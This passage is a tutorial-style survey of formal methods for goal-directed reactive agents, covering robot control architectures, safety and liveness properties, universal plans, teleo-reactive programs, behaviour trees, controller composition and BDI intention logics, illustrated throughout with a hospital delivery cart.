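# Formal foundations for autonomous systems that pursue goals and react, and the verification of learned controllers

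## What does it mean to pursue a goal while reacting to the world?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works for long stretches without a person directing each step. Warehouse robots, flight-control computers and driverless cars are examples. Each has a goal to pursue in surroundings that change whether or not it acts. Since the 1980s, researchers in logic, control theory, robotics and artificial intelligence have tried to describe such systems precisely enough to support proofs. This became harder when neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training, began to take over tasks that engineers used to program by hand.

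A delivery cart in a hospital has to bring a load to a dock through a corridor that a person may block. The *agent* is the part of the system that observes the surroundings and chooses actions to meet the goal. Its *environment* is everything it interacts with, which here includes the corridor, the dock and the person. Driving on, turning and stopping are *controllable* actions because the agent chooses them. The person stepping into the corridor is *uncontrollable* because it can happen at any moment and the agent can only respond. A *plan* is a course of action the agent works out before it starts, such as "drive to the corridor, go through it, turn left, stop at the dock". A *controller* is the rule, program or network that maps what the agent observes to its next action.

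Suppose the cart carries out its plan without checking whether the world has changed. If the person steps into the corridor just after the cart sets off, the cart's next step is still to go through the corridor. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two ways in which this goes wrong on real robots. The world may change while the planner is still computing, so that the plan is out of date by the time it is ready. Or one step may turn out differently from what the planner expected, and the robot then carries out all the later steps in the wrong situation. Roboticists called the second case "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop. The robot's place in its plan amounts to a belief about the world, and a robot that executes its plan blindly doesn't check whether that belief is true.

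The opposite policy is to keep no plan at all. A rule such as "if something is ahead, stop; otherwise drive" uses only the present sensor reading, so it cannot become outdated. But the rule includes nothing about reaching the dock, so a cart can follow it exactly and still stand in front of the same person all afternoon. A designer may choose the rules with a goal in mind, as in teleo-reactive programs, but then somebody has to show that following them leads to the goal. Pure reaction also depends heavily on the sensors. Gat gives the example of a robot that steers by sonar. At some angles a smooth wall reflects the sound away and vanishes from the readings, so a robot without memory may drive into an obstacle that it detected a moment earlier.

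### How robotics met the problem

Until about 1985 most robot builders in artificial intelligence used a design that Gat calls sense-plan-act. A sensing system turned raw readings into a model of the world, a planner turned the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carried the plan out. Information flowed only from sensing to planning to execution. Researchers put nearly all their effort into modelling and planning because they thought execution was the easy part.

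Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the robot's control system into behaviours, each running from sensors to motors, rather than into functions such as sensing and planning. He ordered these behaviours by "levels of competence". At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders about without hitting things, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. Map-making and route planning come at level 3, and at level 7, the highest, the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. The engineers build and debug level 0 first, then add the next layer on top and never alter level 0 again.

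Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over the role of a lower one. Each layer is a network of small finite-state machines connected by wires. Each machine is always in one of a fixed list of states and changes state when triggered by a message or a timer. A machine in a higher layer can suppress a message entering a lower-layer machine and substitute its own, or inhibit a message leaving it. The lower layer keeps running, so the robot still avoids obstacles if the higher layer has nothing useful to send in time.

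Brooks designed the subsumption architecture partly to handle conflicting goals. His example is a robot that inspects railway tracks. When a train approaches, getting off the tracks matters far more than inspecting the last ten ties, but the robot must still keep its balance while getting off. The architecture's layers pursue their goals in parallel, and suppression determines which commands reach the motors, so the robot doesn't have to choose between goals early.

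The early subsumption robots were quick, and by Gat's account much faster than robots that planned. The most ambitious, Herbert, looked for soda cans in an office and brought them back. The approach seems to have reached its limit with Herbert. Gat found no record of it completing the task without a fault, and he knew of no later subsumption robot that had matched its abilities. His verdict needs some caution because he had a competing design, but he also quotes an independent complaint by the roboticists Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried subsumption themselves. They found that engineers cannot design the layers separately, because upper layers reach into the inner workings of lower ones, and that a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of everything. The low level should also sometimes overrule the high one, but the architecture gives the high level priority.

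Gat's small robot Tooth, finished in 1989, collected styrofoam cups and carried them to a light beacon. It and a similar outdoor robot ran many dozens of trials without failing, although their job was much easier than Herbert's. Their higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them. Neither robot had a way to receive a new task, so someone had to rewrite Tooth's program to make it do something else.

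Around 1991 at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at much the same answer, which put a planner above a plan executor above feedback control. Gat explains the division by what each layer remembers:

- The feedback layer keeps almost no memory. It ties sensors directly to motors, computes each response within a fixed time, and must notice when it has failed at its job.
- The plan executor remembers the past. It selects which feedback behaviour should run now and deals with surprises, but it does no searching.
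- The planner makes predictions about the future. It may take so long that the robot switches behaviour several times before an answer arrives.

A robot called Alfred shows how the layers work together. In a 1993 contest, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a complete map but not its starting position. Its feedback layer followed walls and always applied a safety rule. After a collision, the robot backed up or stopped. It stopped if an obstacle was very near, slowed down if one was further off, and otherwise sped up gradually. The plan executor followed a wall and recorded the turns. The planner compared that record with the map until only one position fitted, then searched for a path. When an obstacle stood directly ahead, the feedback layer had no information for choosing a side, so it left the choice to the plan executor. Alfred was the only robot to complete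 the event, though it had to be told when the coffeepot was near because it had no sensor for coffeepots.

This is a sensible way to organise a robot. In the delivery cart, the bottom layer stops for the person, the middle one decides whether to wait or give up, and the top one finds another route. But it is not yet a theory, and Gat himself writes that the guidelines come from experience with robots and algorithms and are not derived from fundamental principles. The evidence that Tooth was reliable is a count of successful trials. To prove anything stronger, we first need an exact way to describe what such a machine does over time.

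### Reactive systems

Software engineers also had that need. In late 1982 the computer scientist David Harel met with Israel Aircraft Industries, which was developing a fighter aircraft, and he soon began advising its avionics team. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls that the engineers could give him the precise algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, but had much more trouble telling him what happens when the pilot presses a certain button. They would find an answer on page 389 of one volume of the documentation, and then someone would remember an exception on page 895 of the other. By the eighth or ninth question, even the air force, which was the customer, did not know the answer.

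In *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, Harel and Pnueli (1985) named this kind of system and singled it out as especially hard to describe. Manna and Pnueli's book on verifying reactive systems defines one as a system that "maintains an ongoing interaction with its environment" and does not compute a final value. Operating systems, the programs that run industrial plants, and the cart are all reactive systems. A compiler, by contrast, reads a file, writes another and stops, so one can judge it by comparing its output with its input.

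Roboticists use "reactive" for a robot that responds to its sensors with little or no memory or planning. Harel and Pnueli use the term much more broadly. A cart with a planner, a plan executor and a feedback layer is reactive in their sense because it has to keep responding to events for as long as it runs.

If there is no final output to check, correctness must depend on the whole run. Pnueli (1990) therefore held that we should specify and analyse reactive systems by the sequences of states or events they generate. The sequence of states in one run is a *trace*, and a *specification* is a precise statement of which traces are correct.

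### Safety and liveness

Requirements on traces come in two basic kinds. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as the cart touching the person. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the cart reaching the dock. Joseph Sifakis, who has proposed a general model of agents, calls a safety property an invariant goal. Neither kind is enough alone, since a cart that never leaves its charging point meets the safety requirement, and one that drives through whatever is in its way may well meet the liveness requirement.

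Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat every trace as infinite; if a program stops, its last state repeats for ever. A property P is then simply a set of infinite traces, and a system has the property if all its traces lie in P. Their two definitions turn on what can still happen after a finite beginning:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a point after which no continuation can bring it back into P. Once the cart has hit someone, nothing that follows undoes it.
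- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P. However long the cart has dawdled, it could still reach the dock.

Most things people want combine safety and liveness. "Reach the dock without touching anyone" combines the safety property of never touching anyone with the liveness property of eventually reaching the dock, and is neither kind of property by itself. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let C be the smallest safety property that contains it. C excludes exactly those traces with a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a trace in P. Let L consist of P together with every trace outside C. The traces in both C and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because any finite beginning either has a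 continuation in P, which is also in L, or has only continuations that lie outside C and so in L.

Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad thing. To prove liveness, one typically looks for a quantity that falls as the system runs and cannot fall forever, such as the number of corridor sections between the cart and the dock.

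Goals are not always liveness properties, and reactions are not always safety properties. "Whenever someone asks the cart to move aside, it eventually does" is a liveness property that describes a reaction. A goal with a deadline, such as "Reach the dock within ten minutes", is a safety property under these definitions, because after ten minutes without arrival no continuation can satisfy it.

Whether a controller can guarantee liveness also depends on the environment. If the corridor is the only way to the dock and the person never leaves it, no controller can reach the dock without touching the person. Any guarantee of arrival therefore needs an *environment assumption*, a condition on the environment without which the guarantee does not hold, such as that the person always moves away sooner or later.

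### The cart at its stopping line

The last stretch of the journey is simple enough to write out in full. Let x be the distance in metres from the cart to a stopping line at the dock. At each step the cart moves forward by u metres, so that the next distance, written x', is

x' = x − u.

This equation is the *plant*, the physical process under control or, as here, the mathematical model of it. The controller is a neural network with a single neuron:

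u = 0.5 ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

A ReLU, or "rectified linear unit", returns a positive number unchanged and turns any negative number into zero. Many large networks consist mostly of these units, connected by adjustable numbers called weights. The weight here is 0.5. Training set that value, not an engineer, so this is a *learned controller*. The cart must never cross the line, where x is below 0, which is a safety property. It must also get x down to 0.1 or less, which is a liveness property.

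The controller and plant running together form a *closed loop*, in which the controller's output changes the distance and the new distance becomes the controller's next input. If the cart starts 2 metres away, the controller outputs u = 1 and the next distance is 1 metre. The distance then falls to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 metres, so after five steps the cart is close enough without crossing the line.

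That calculation is a test, and it covers only a start at 2 metres, not one at 1.7 metres or 40. Nor can a test that ends ever show that a system violates a liveness requirement, because by Alpern and Schneider's definition every finite run has some continuation that meets the requirement. *Verification* means proving that every trace of a given model meets the specification, from every permitted starting distance and for as long as the system runs. A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a system correct when its model can violate the specification. Even a sound method proves something only about the model, here a cart that moves exactly u metres at each step. If a wheel slips on a wet floor, the cart follows a different equation, and the proof does not cover it.

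## Can a goal be turned into reaction rules in advance?

The hospital cart's plan fixes a single order of events, so it fails when a person steps into the corridor. A designer could instead work out beforehand what the cart should do in every situation it might meet, and the cart would repeatedly look up its current situation in these rules. The cart would need only the rules, not the goal the designer used to write them. Several researchers proposed versions of this idea in the late 1980s, and they soon disagreed about whether any machine could hold all the rules.

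### Universal plans

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) uses a planner to turn a goal into reaction rules in advance. From a description of what each action requires and changes, the planner builds one structure, the *universal plan*, that represents every ordinary plan leading to the goal. The behaviour of the environment then determines which part of it the robot executes. In Schoppers's example, a robot stacks toy blocks while a baby knocks some down and moves others. An ordinary plan would need repair each time the baby interfered, but the universal plan already contains a response to the new arrangement.

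In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) objected that such a plan would be far too big. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions. A primitive action is one the robot can carry out at once, so "stop and think" doesn't count.

His argument compares the number of plans with the number of circuits that could hold them. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors, whose readings can occur in any combination, and a actuators that it can switch on or off. There are then 2^n situations and 2^a possible responses to each, which makes (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans. Now build circuits from g gates, each with two inputs and one output. Such a gate has 16 possible types, and each gate input and each actuator must connect to one of the g gates or n sensors. That gives at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits. If there are fewer circuits than plans,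 some plans have no circuit of that size. Taking logarithms, g gates can cover all the plans only if

4g + (2g + a) log₂(g + n) ≥ a · 2^n.

Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates grows on the order of 2^n. The logarithm slows this growth only slightly. With a single actuator, the inequality requires about 20 million gates for 30 sensors and about 12 trillion for 50. Accepting roughly correct actions would not avoid the problem, because merely deciding whether to use that one actuator takes a circuit of this size.

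The count is a weak argument because it describes a typical plan out of all possible ones, and the plans people want aren't typical. A cart that should stop whenever something is ahead can ignore most of its other sensors, so its plan may be tiny. Ginsberg accepted that useful plans might be exceptions, but thought it was up to Schoppers to show that they were. He offered the problem of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations. Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written a universal plan for it, but the plan relied on sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg thought that working out this information was the difficult part of the problem.

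His remarks about the baby are more persuasive than the count. A person whose block keeps disappearing might carry both blocks over together or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is. Small changes in the situation can change the right action, which makes a compact table hard to find.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) answered that a universal plan is a cache, a store of answers worked out earlier, which uses more space so that the robot can respond faster. Schoppers defended using more space, but not taking this to the extreme. Ginsberg had classed Pengi, a video-game-playing program co-authored by David Chapman, as an approximate universal plan. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman rejected that description and presented Blockhead, a similar system that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently. *Ginsberg Replies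 to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) then distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from those that cover some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg's original article had never objected to preparing for all the reasonably likely events, so by this stage the dispute was mostly about plans that cover every situation.

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) later settled part of this question in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They required a universal plan never to recommend an action whose preconditions fail, to report success exactly when the goal holds, and to reach the goal in finitely many steps whenever it is reachable from the present state. They proved that no universal plan can meet these requirements for every planning problem while being both small and fast, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists widely believe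 it does not. "Small" and "fast" mean that memory and computing time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

To prove this, they constructed, for each n, a planning problem whose starting state can encode any logical formula made of three-variable clauses over n variables. The goal is reachable exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and no solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions. A single small, fast universal plan could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had shown in 1982 that this would collapse the hierarchy. The constructed problem is otherwise simple, since no action undoes anything and each has at most two preconditions.

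The task becomes easy if either requirement is dropped. A decision tree with one level for each fact about the world finds the action quickly but takes exponential space. A planner that starts afresh at every step and outputs only the first action of its plan can be small but may be very slow. That planner must also look for shortest plans. Otherwise, as an example from Jonsson and Bäckström shows, each new plan can begin by undoing the last step, so that the agent switches one fact on and off forever. The theorem applies to methods that have to work for all problems, so the cart's few rules can still be small, fast and complete.

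### Compiling goals into circuits

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling also wanted to do the reasoning before the robot started. Kaelbling's *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* (1987) does not count a robot as reactive if it executes its plan blindly. She and Rosenschein proposed *situated automata*, circuits that respond continuously to their inputs and contain no sentences for the robot to reason with.

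Such a circuit can still carry information about the world. A wire's value carries the information that p if p is true in every situation in which the wire could have that value. Suppose a wire in the cart is on only when the sonar has just received an echo, and only an obstacle can produce an echo. Then "on" carries the information that there is an obstacle. But "off" does not carry the information that the corridor is clear, because sonar can miss a smooth wall, as in Gat's example. A designer can prove statements like these from a model of the circuit and its surroundings, and in this sense can prove what the robot "knows".

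Kaelbling's compiler Gapps takes a goal and a set of *goal-reduction rules* and produces the part of the circuit that chooses actions. *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (Nilsson, 1994) gives the basic form of these rules as "to achieve φ when ψ holds, do α". For the cart, one rule might be "to achieve being at the dock, when the path is clear, move". Other rules reduce one goal to another, such as the goal of being at the dock to the goal of having a clear path. Gapps follows these reductions until it reaches actions, then turns the result into circuitry before the robot starts. The programmer controls the details less closely than in a hand-written program, because the compiler does some of the searching.

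This doesn't fully answer Ginsberg's objection. The compiler finishes before the run, so the circuit has to cover every contingency that might arise. Ginsberg also pointed out that Rosenschein and Kaelbling put a perception component in front of the action circuit and allowed it to compute anything from the raw sensor readings. The perception component could do the planning itself and send a signal that amounts to "take action 1 now", so a small action circuit is weak evidence that the whole task is easy.

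### Teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson's own proposal was a way of writing the rules that makes their connection to the goal visible. A *teleo-reactive sequence* is an ordered list of rules,

K₁ → a₁
K₂ → a₂
…
Kₘ → aₘ.

Each K is a condition on the agent's sensor readings or its stored model of the world, and each a is an action. The agent always carries out the action paired with the first true condition in the list. K₁ is the goal, and a₁ is to do nothing.

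The actions can be *durative*, meaning they continue indefinitely. "Move forward one metre" is a discrete action that ends by itself, whereas "move" continues for as long as its condition is the first true one in the list. Nilsson therefore thinks of the rules as an electrical circuit in which every condition is evaluated continuously. A rule's action may itself be another list of rules. The conditions of both lists are still checked continuously, so the upper list can redirect the agent at any moment, whereas a routine in an ordinary program waits for any routine it calls to finish.

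A programmer writes the list of rules backwards from the goal. In Nilsson's example, a simulated robot must grab a bar. It can grab the bar if it is at the bar's centre and facing it. It gets there by moving along the bar's midline while facing the bar. If it is on the midline but facing elsewhere, it rotates. If it is off the midline but facing a suitable part of the midline, it moves. In all other cases it rotates. Each action normally makes a condition further up the list true.

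A sequence has what Nilsson calls the *regression property* if, for each rule after the first, Kᵢ is the regression of some higher condition Kⱼ through the action aᵢ. This means that Kᵢ is the weakest condition under which carrying on with aᵢ eventually makes Kⱼ true. A sequence is *complete* if at least one of its conditions is true in every possible situation. A sequence with both properties is *universal*, and Nilsson states that it always achieves its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors.

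He regards this as easy to see. Let i be the number of the first rule whose condition is true; completeness guarantees that there is one. If i is 1, the agent has reached its goal. Otherwise it carries out aᵢ, which eventually makes some higher condition true, so i falls. Until then Kᵢ stays true, because it holds wherever continuing aᵢ would succeed, which includes every point on the way. Since i starts at m or below and keeps falling, it reaches 1 after at most m − 1 changes of action.

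This is a liveness proof in which the rule number is the quantity that decreases. It sets no deadline, because each action may take any finite time. It also shows why these programs recover well. If somebody pulls the bar away, a rule further down the list becomes the first true one, and the agent starts again from there. If the agent lands in a better position than expected, it skips the rules in between. Nilsson also claims, reasonably but without proof, that the agent will still reach its goal despite occasional errors if the environment doesn't frustrate its actions too often, but he doesn't define "too often".

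Nilsson's experiments support it informally, though he gives no success rates. Simulated robots built structures out of bars and completed the work correctly when another robot had done part of it. A real robot with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors followed walls and corridors in an office, coping with people in the hallways and with deliberate attempts to confuse it. Nilsson also reports that this robustness can hide mistakes, because a program containing them may work rather well until someone has built a larger program on top of it.

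Nilsson also addressed the problem of size by allowing rules to contain variables. A three-rule program called *goto* can therefore drive a robot to any location: if the robot is there, do nothing; if it is heading towards the location, move; otherwise, rotate. A program called *amble* adds obstacles. If the direct path is clear, it runs *goto*. If not, it picks a point to one side of the obstacle and runs itself with that point as the new destination. A table would need separate entries for every location, while these programs create only the circuitry that the current destination requires. But *amble* relies on perception to determine whether a path is clear and where the intermediate point should be, so some of the planning is again left to perception.

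The scheme assumes that computing the conditions takes far less time than any important event in the agent's surroundings, and Nilsson recommends it only where this is true. The scheme also uses extra computation, because the agent keeps evaluating conditions that are irrelevant to its current situation.

### The cart's program

For the cart, a natural first attempt is

at-dock → do nothing
path-clear → move
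true → wait.

The program is complete because its last condition always holds. The cart waits while a person is in the corridor and moves when the person leaves. The program lacks the regression property, even though it looks correct, because the property requires that waiting eventually make the path clear, and the cart's waiting has no effect on the person. Nilsson suggested that a verifier with a model of what actions do could check the regression property and report any rules that violate it. In this program, it would flag the third rule.

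A proof of arrival therefore needs an environment assumption, but the earlier assumption that the person always eventually moves away is too weak if the person can also come back. The first true rule may then alternate between 3 and 2 forever, so its number can't be the falling quantity. The distance to the dock can be, if we also assume that the cart never rolls back and that every clear spell lasts long enough for it to advance by some fixed amount. If it advances at least 10 centimetres in each spell, it needs at most 200 spells to travel a 20-metre corridor. If the spells could be arbitrarily short, each might be half as long as the one before, and the cart could keep advancing forever without reaching the dock.

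A designer could make the cart less dependent on the person by adding a rule above "wait" that sends the cart down another corridor when one is open. That rule has the regression property if the detour leads to the dock or to a clear path. The person can still keep the cart from its goal by blocking both corridors.

So far, this only concerns whether the cart arrives. Whether it touches the person depends on how soon *path-clear* turns false and how quickly the cart can brake, and neither appears in the rules. Nilsson's guarantee covers goals the agent has to achieve, and he listed as future work how an agent might continuously avoid some conditions while achieving others. In the terms of the previous section, universality gives a liveness property, but safety needs a separate argument.

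### Behaviour trees

Robot programmers today often write rules of this kind as *behaviour trees*. These come from the computer games industry, where programmers wanted to reuse pieces of a character's behaviour without rewriting the rest. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) describe them in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*. The leaves of a behaviour tree are conditions and actions. The root sends out a signal called a *tick* at regular intervals, and every node that receives it returns Success, Failure or Running. A condition returns Success if true and Failure if false. An action can also return Running, meaning it is still under way.

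The inner nodes determine which children receive the tick. A *Sequence* ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running, and returns that value. If all its children return Success, so does the Sequence. A *Fallback* does the same, except that it stops at the first child that returns Success or Running, and returns Failure only if all its children fail.

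Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that looks for a ball, picks it up and carries it to a bin. On the way, somebody takes the ball and puts it on the floor. At the next tick the condition "ball close" returns Failure, so the tick no longer reaches the action that approaches the bin. The robot goes back to the ball, although nobody wrote a rule for having a ball taken away.

Their construction turns a teleo-reactive program into a behaviour tree by putting each condition and its action under a Sequence, then putting these Sequences in order under one Fallback. The actions return only Running. If a condition is false, its Sequence fails and the Fallback tries the next one. At the first true condition, the tick reaches the action, which returns Running, so the Fallback stops. The tree therefore selects the action of the first true condition, as the program does. The cart's tree is a Fallback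 over "at-dock, then do nothing", "path-clear, then move" and "wait".

Behaviour trees generalise teleo-reactive programs in this sense, but they don't let a designer specify any new behaviour. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, compared them by which action each selects after a given history of inputs. They call a controller *reactive* if its choice depends only on the current input, a much narrower meaning than Harel and Pnueli's. Without separate memory, teleo-reactive programs, decision trees and behaviour trees can each express every reactive controller and no others. A teleo-reactive program can do this with one rule for each possible input, using that exact input as the condition, but this reproduces Schoppers's table, with 2^n rules for n yes-or-no facts. The theorem shows that a suitable program exists but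 sets no useful limit on its size.

Finite-state machines can do strictly more because they store their current state. When the cart returns from the dock, its sensors may read the same in the middle of the corridor as they did on the way out, and a reactive controller must then choose the same action in both directions. A sensor that detects the load would solve the problem by showing whether the cart has delivered it. Otherwise, the designer must add a variable to store "delivered". Biggar and colleagues show that all these kinds of controller become equally expressive when given such variables.

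They argue that the extra power makes behaviour trees somewhat harder to read. An engineer can imitate any finite-state machine with a behaviour tree by storing the machine's current state in a variable and giving each state its own branch. But then the order of the branches means nothing, and no branch can be understood by itself. Drawing the state machine would be clearer. Conditions that depend on the past also make a tree harder to understand, though to a lesser degree. With a rule such as "if you have opened the door, walk through", an observer can't predict what the robot will do at an open door without knowing what it did earlier, whereas "if the door is open" requires no history.

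Some memory is hard to avoid, though. In *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) consider a robot that recharges when its battery falls below 10 per cent. After a moment of charging, the level is back above the threshold and the robot leaves, but it returns almost at once. Their remedy is a variable that keeps it charging for longer. Nilsson assumed a similar remedy, also a form of memory, without putting it in his rules. He gave his robots' conditions some hysteresis, which means that a condition that has switched does not switch back until the measured value has moved some way past the threshold.

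### Verifying a tree and its parts

In *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) worked out when a designer can change one branch of a verified tree without verifying the whole tree again. They translate trees and teleo-reactive programs into the same kind of graph, which has no cycles. Its nodes are actions or conditions, and its arrows are labelled with return values. To select an action, the robot starts at a fixed node and follows the arrow that matches the value returned at each node. When no arrow matches, it carries out the action at the current node.

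A *module* is a group of nodes that the rest of the graph can treat as a single node. All arrows into the group lead to its starting node. If an arrow labelled with a given value leaves the group, every node in the group that returns that value leads either to the same outside node or to another node in the group. A module resembles a function in a program, with one entry point and a fixed continuation for each result. In a behaviour tree, the modules correspond to the subtrees. The graphs of behaviour trees are exactly those that break down, module by module, into simple chains whose arrows are labelled with at most two different values. Teleo-reactive programs need only one value, so behaviour trees are structurally more general.

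The main result is that, for any deterministic method of verification, replacing a module is no harder to verify than replacing a single action. One sufficient condition is easy to check: if the new part returns the same relevant values in the same situations as the old one, and guarantees everything the old one guaranteed, the designer can replace the old part in any verified structure without looking at the rest.

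They tried this on a model of a solar-powered drone that has to photograph a place whose location it learns during the flight. The specification required the drone to have landed whenever its battery was empty, to be on the ground or at high altitude in a storm, and to take the photograph eventually. They wrote it in linear temporal logic, a language for properties of traces, and checked it with the program Spot.

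The first design checked the weather before the battery, and Spot found a trace in which the drone kept avoiding wind until its battery ran out in the air. Checking the battery first fixed this, but the drone then landed to recharge and never took off again. It was safer but no longer achieved its goal. The check succeeded after the designers added an action that made the drone climb.

The successful proof depends on the designers' assumptions about the drone's environment. In their model, the battery and the weather worsen only one stage at a time, so calm weather never turns directly into a storm. For the photograph, they also assumed that from some moment on the weather stays calm and the light stays bright forever, which rules out night after that moment. They intended this to allow many storms before the drone gets its chance. A weaker assumption, that calm and bright spells keep returning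 and last long enough, would be more realistic but would need another proof.

They also describe each action by a formula and never examine the controller that performs it. The formula for flying to the goal, for example, specifies that a drone that stays in the air eventually arrives. The proof shows that the tree combines its actions correctly if each action satisfies its formula. If a neural network flies the drone, someone still has to prove that the network satisfies the formula.

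Other tools check behaviour trees directly. BehaVerify translates a description of the tree and its variables into a model for nuXmv, a model checker, which examines all the traces that the model allows and returns a counterexample if one violates the specification. Practical behaviour trees usually have a shared memory called a blackboard, so the model includes the values stored there as well as the position of the tick. In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) extend BehaVerify so that a tree can contain monitors that warn of violations while it runs. They can then use nuXmv to check that the tree, together with its planned response to a warning, satisfies a property that the tree alone does not.

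### Chaining continuous controllers

Conditions such as "path clear" divide the world's possible states into a few large sets. Robert Burridge, Alfred Rizzi and Daniel Koditschek needed a comparable method for a robot whose state varies continuously. In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999), they had a robot arm bat a ball with a flat paddle until the ball came to rest at a chosen place on the paddle. An obstacle divided the workspace, so the robot had to let go of the ball for a while instead of carrying it across.

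No single controller could do this from every starting state. Each of their controllers had a *goal set*, the states it would bring the system to, and a *domain*, the states from which it was sure to get there. One controller *prepares* another if its goal set lies inside the other's domain. The designer starts with the controller that finishes the task, adds one that prepares it, then one that prepares either of these, and so on, until the domains cover as much of the workspace as possible. At each moment, the robot considers the controllers whose domains contain its current state and uses the one nearest in this chain to the controller that finishes the task.

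The cart can do the same on its way to the stopping line. Suppose the halving controller from the previous section works only within 3 metres of the line, because the cart can't measure the distance accurately from further away. From any greater distance, a corridor controller can move the cart forward 1 metre at each step until it is between 2 and 3 metres from the line, inside the halving controller's domain. A cart that starts 40 metres away takes 37 steps to reach 3 metres. Halving then brings it to 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.1875 and 0.094 metres, so it is within the required 0.1 metres after a total of 42 steps. If somebody pushes it back to 5 metres on the way, the corridor controller takes over again.

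Sequential composition has the same structure as a teleo-reactive sequence in which Kᵢ is "the state is in the domain of controller i". Preparation corresponds to the regression property, and completeness means that the domains cover every possible state. Colledanchise and Ögren show that behaviour trees generalise sequential composition too. The continuous version can also provide the safety guarantee that Nilsson's rules lack. If each controller keeps the system inside that controller's domain until the system reaches the controller's goal set, and no domain contains a forbidden state, then the system avoids the forbidden states throughout the sequence. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek used this method to guarantee that a ball starting in the safe part of the workspace stays there and reaches the goal.

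The hard part is finding the domains. An engineer may be able to derive one from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trace towards the goal. Underestimating a domain only leaves some usable starting states uncovered, but overestimating it breaks the guarantee, because the robot may then switch to a controller in a state from which that controller fails.

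## How can an agent that chooses among its goals be verified?

The designer of a behaviour tree puts its goals in order in advance, but an autonomous system may have to choose among goals as they arrive. While the hospital cart is taking linen to the dock, its battery may run low, and a nurse may ask for a drip stand at the other end of the building. The cart then needs a record of its goals so that it can add, postpone or drop them.

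A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent keeps such a record. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its environment, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. When a goal arrives, the agent chooses from plans that a programmer wrote in advance rather than computing a new controller.

### Intention as commitment

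The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions have their own role in reasoning. Most philosophical theories instead reduce them to some combination of beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1991) explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that Bratman treats intentions as partial plans that the agent has committed to carrying out.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, analysed three roles that Bratman gave to intentions. An intention sets the agent the problem of finding a way to do what it intends. It also rules out conflicting intentions. Someone who has only one egg and intends to hard-boil it can't reasonably intend to make an omelette as well. Finally, the agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and tries again if they fail.

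Commitment also limits deliberation. Suppose the cart needs four seconds to compare two corridors, and somebody enters or leaves one of them every three seconds. If the cart restarts the comparison at every change, it never sets off. A committed cart chooses the main corridor once and doesn't reconsider just because the side corridor has emptied. But a cart that never reconsiders is again executing its plan blindly, so a theory of intention has to specify when the agent may abandon an intention.

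Cohen and Levesque do this with the *persistent goal*. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it believes p is false now, wants p to be true later, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. They define intention in terms of such goals. Since this could keep an agent working on a pointless task, they also let a commitment depend on a reason, so that the agent may drop the commitment when it stops believing the reason.

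Rao and Georgeff's logic instead treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, and represents the future as a tree of possibilities. It distinguishes agents by when they give up an intention. A *blindly committed* agent gives one up only when it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives one up when it no longer believes success is possible. An *open-minded* agent gives one up when it has succeeded or no longer wants the result.

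If a person steps into the corridor, the cart should stop but keep its intention, because it hasn't arrived yet and still can. If a fire door closes the main corridor, the cart should give up that route but keep the goal, because the side corridor still leads to the dock. If the dock shuts down permanently, a single-minded cart gives up the delivery, while a blindly committed one keeps trying. If somebody cancels the order, a single-minded cart still delivers the linen because the dock is reachable. An open-minded cart drops the intention, provided that the cancellation message removes its desire to deliver.

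These logics describe ideal agents, so a theorem about single-minded agents doesn't show that any particular program is single-minded. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, observed that the theories and the working programs had developed with little or no connection.

### One reasoning cycle

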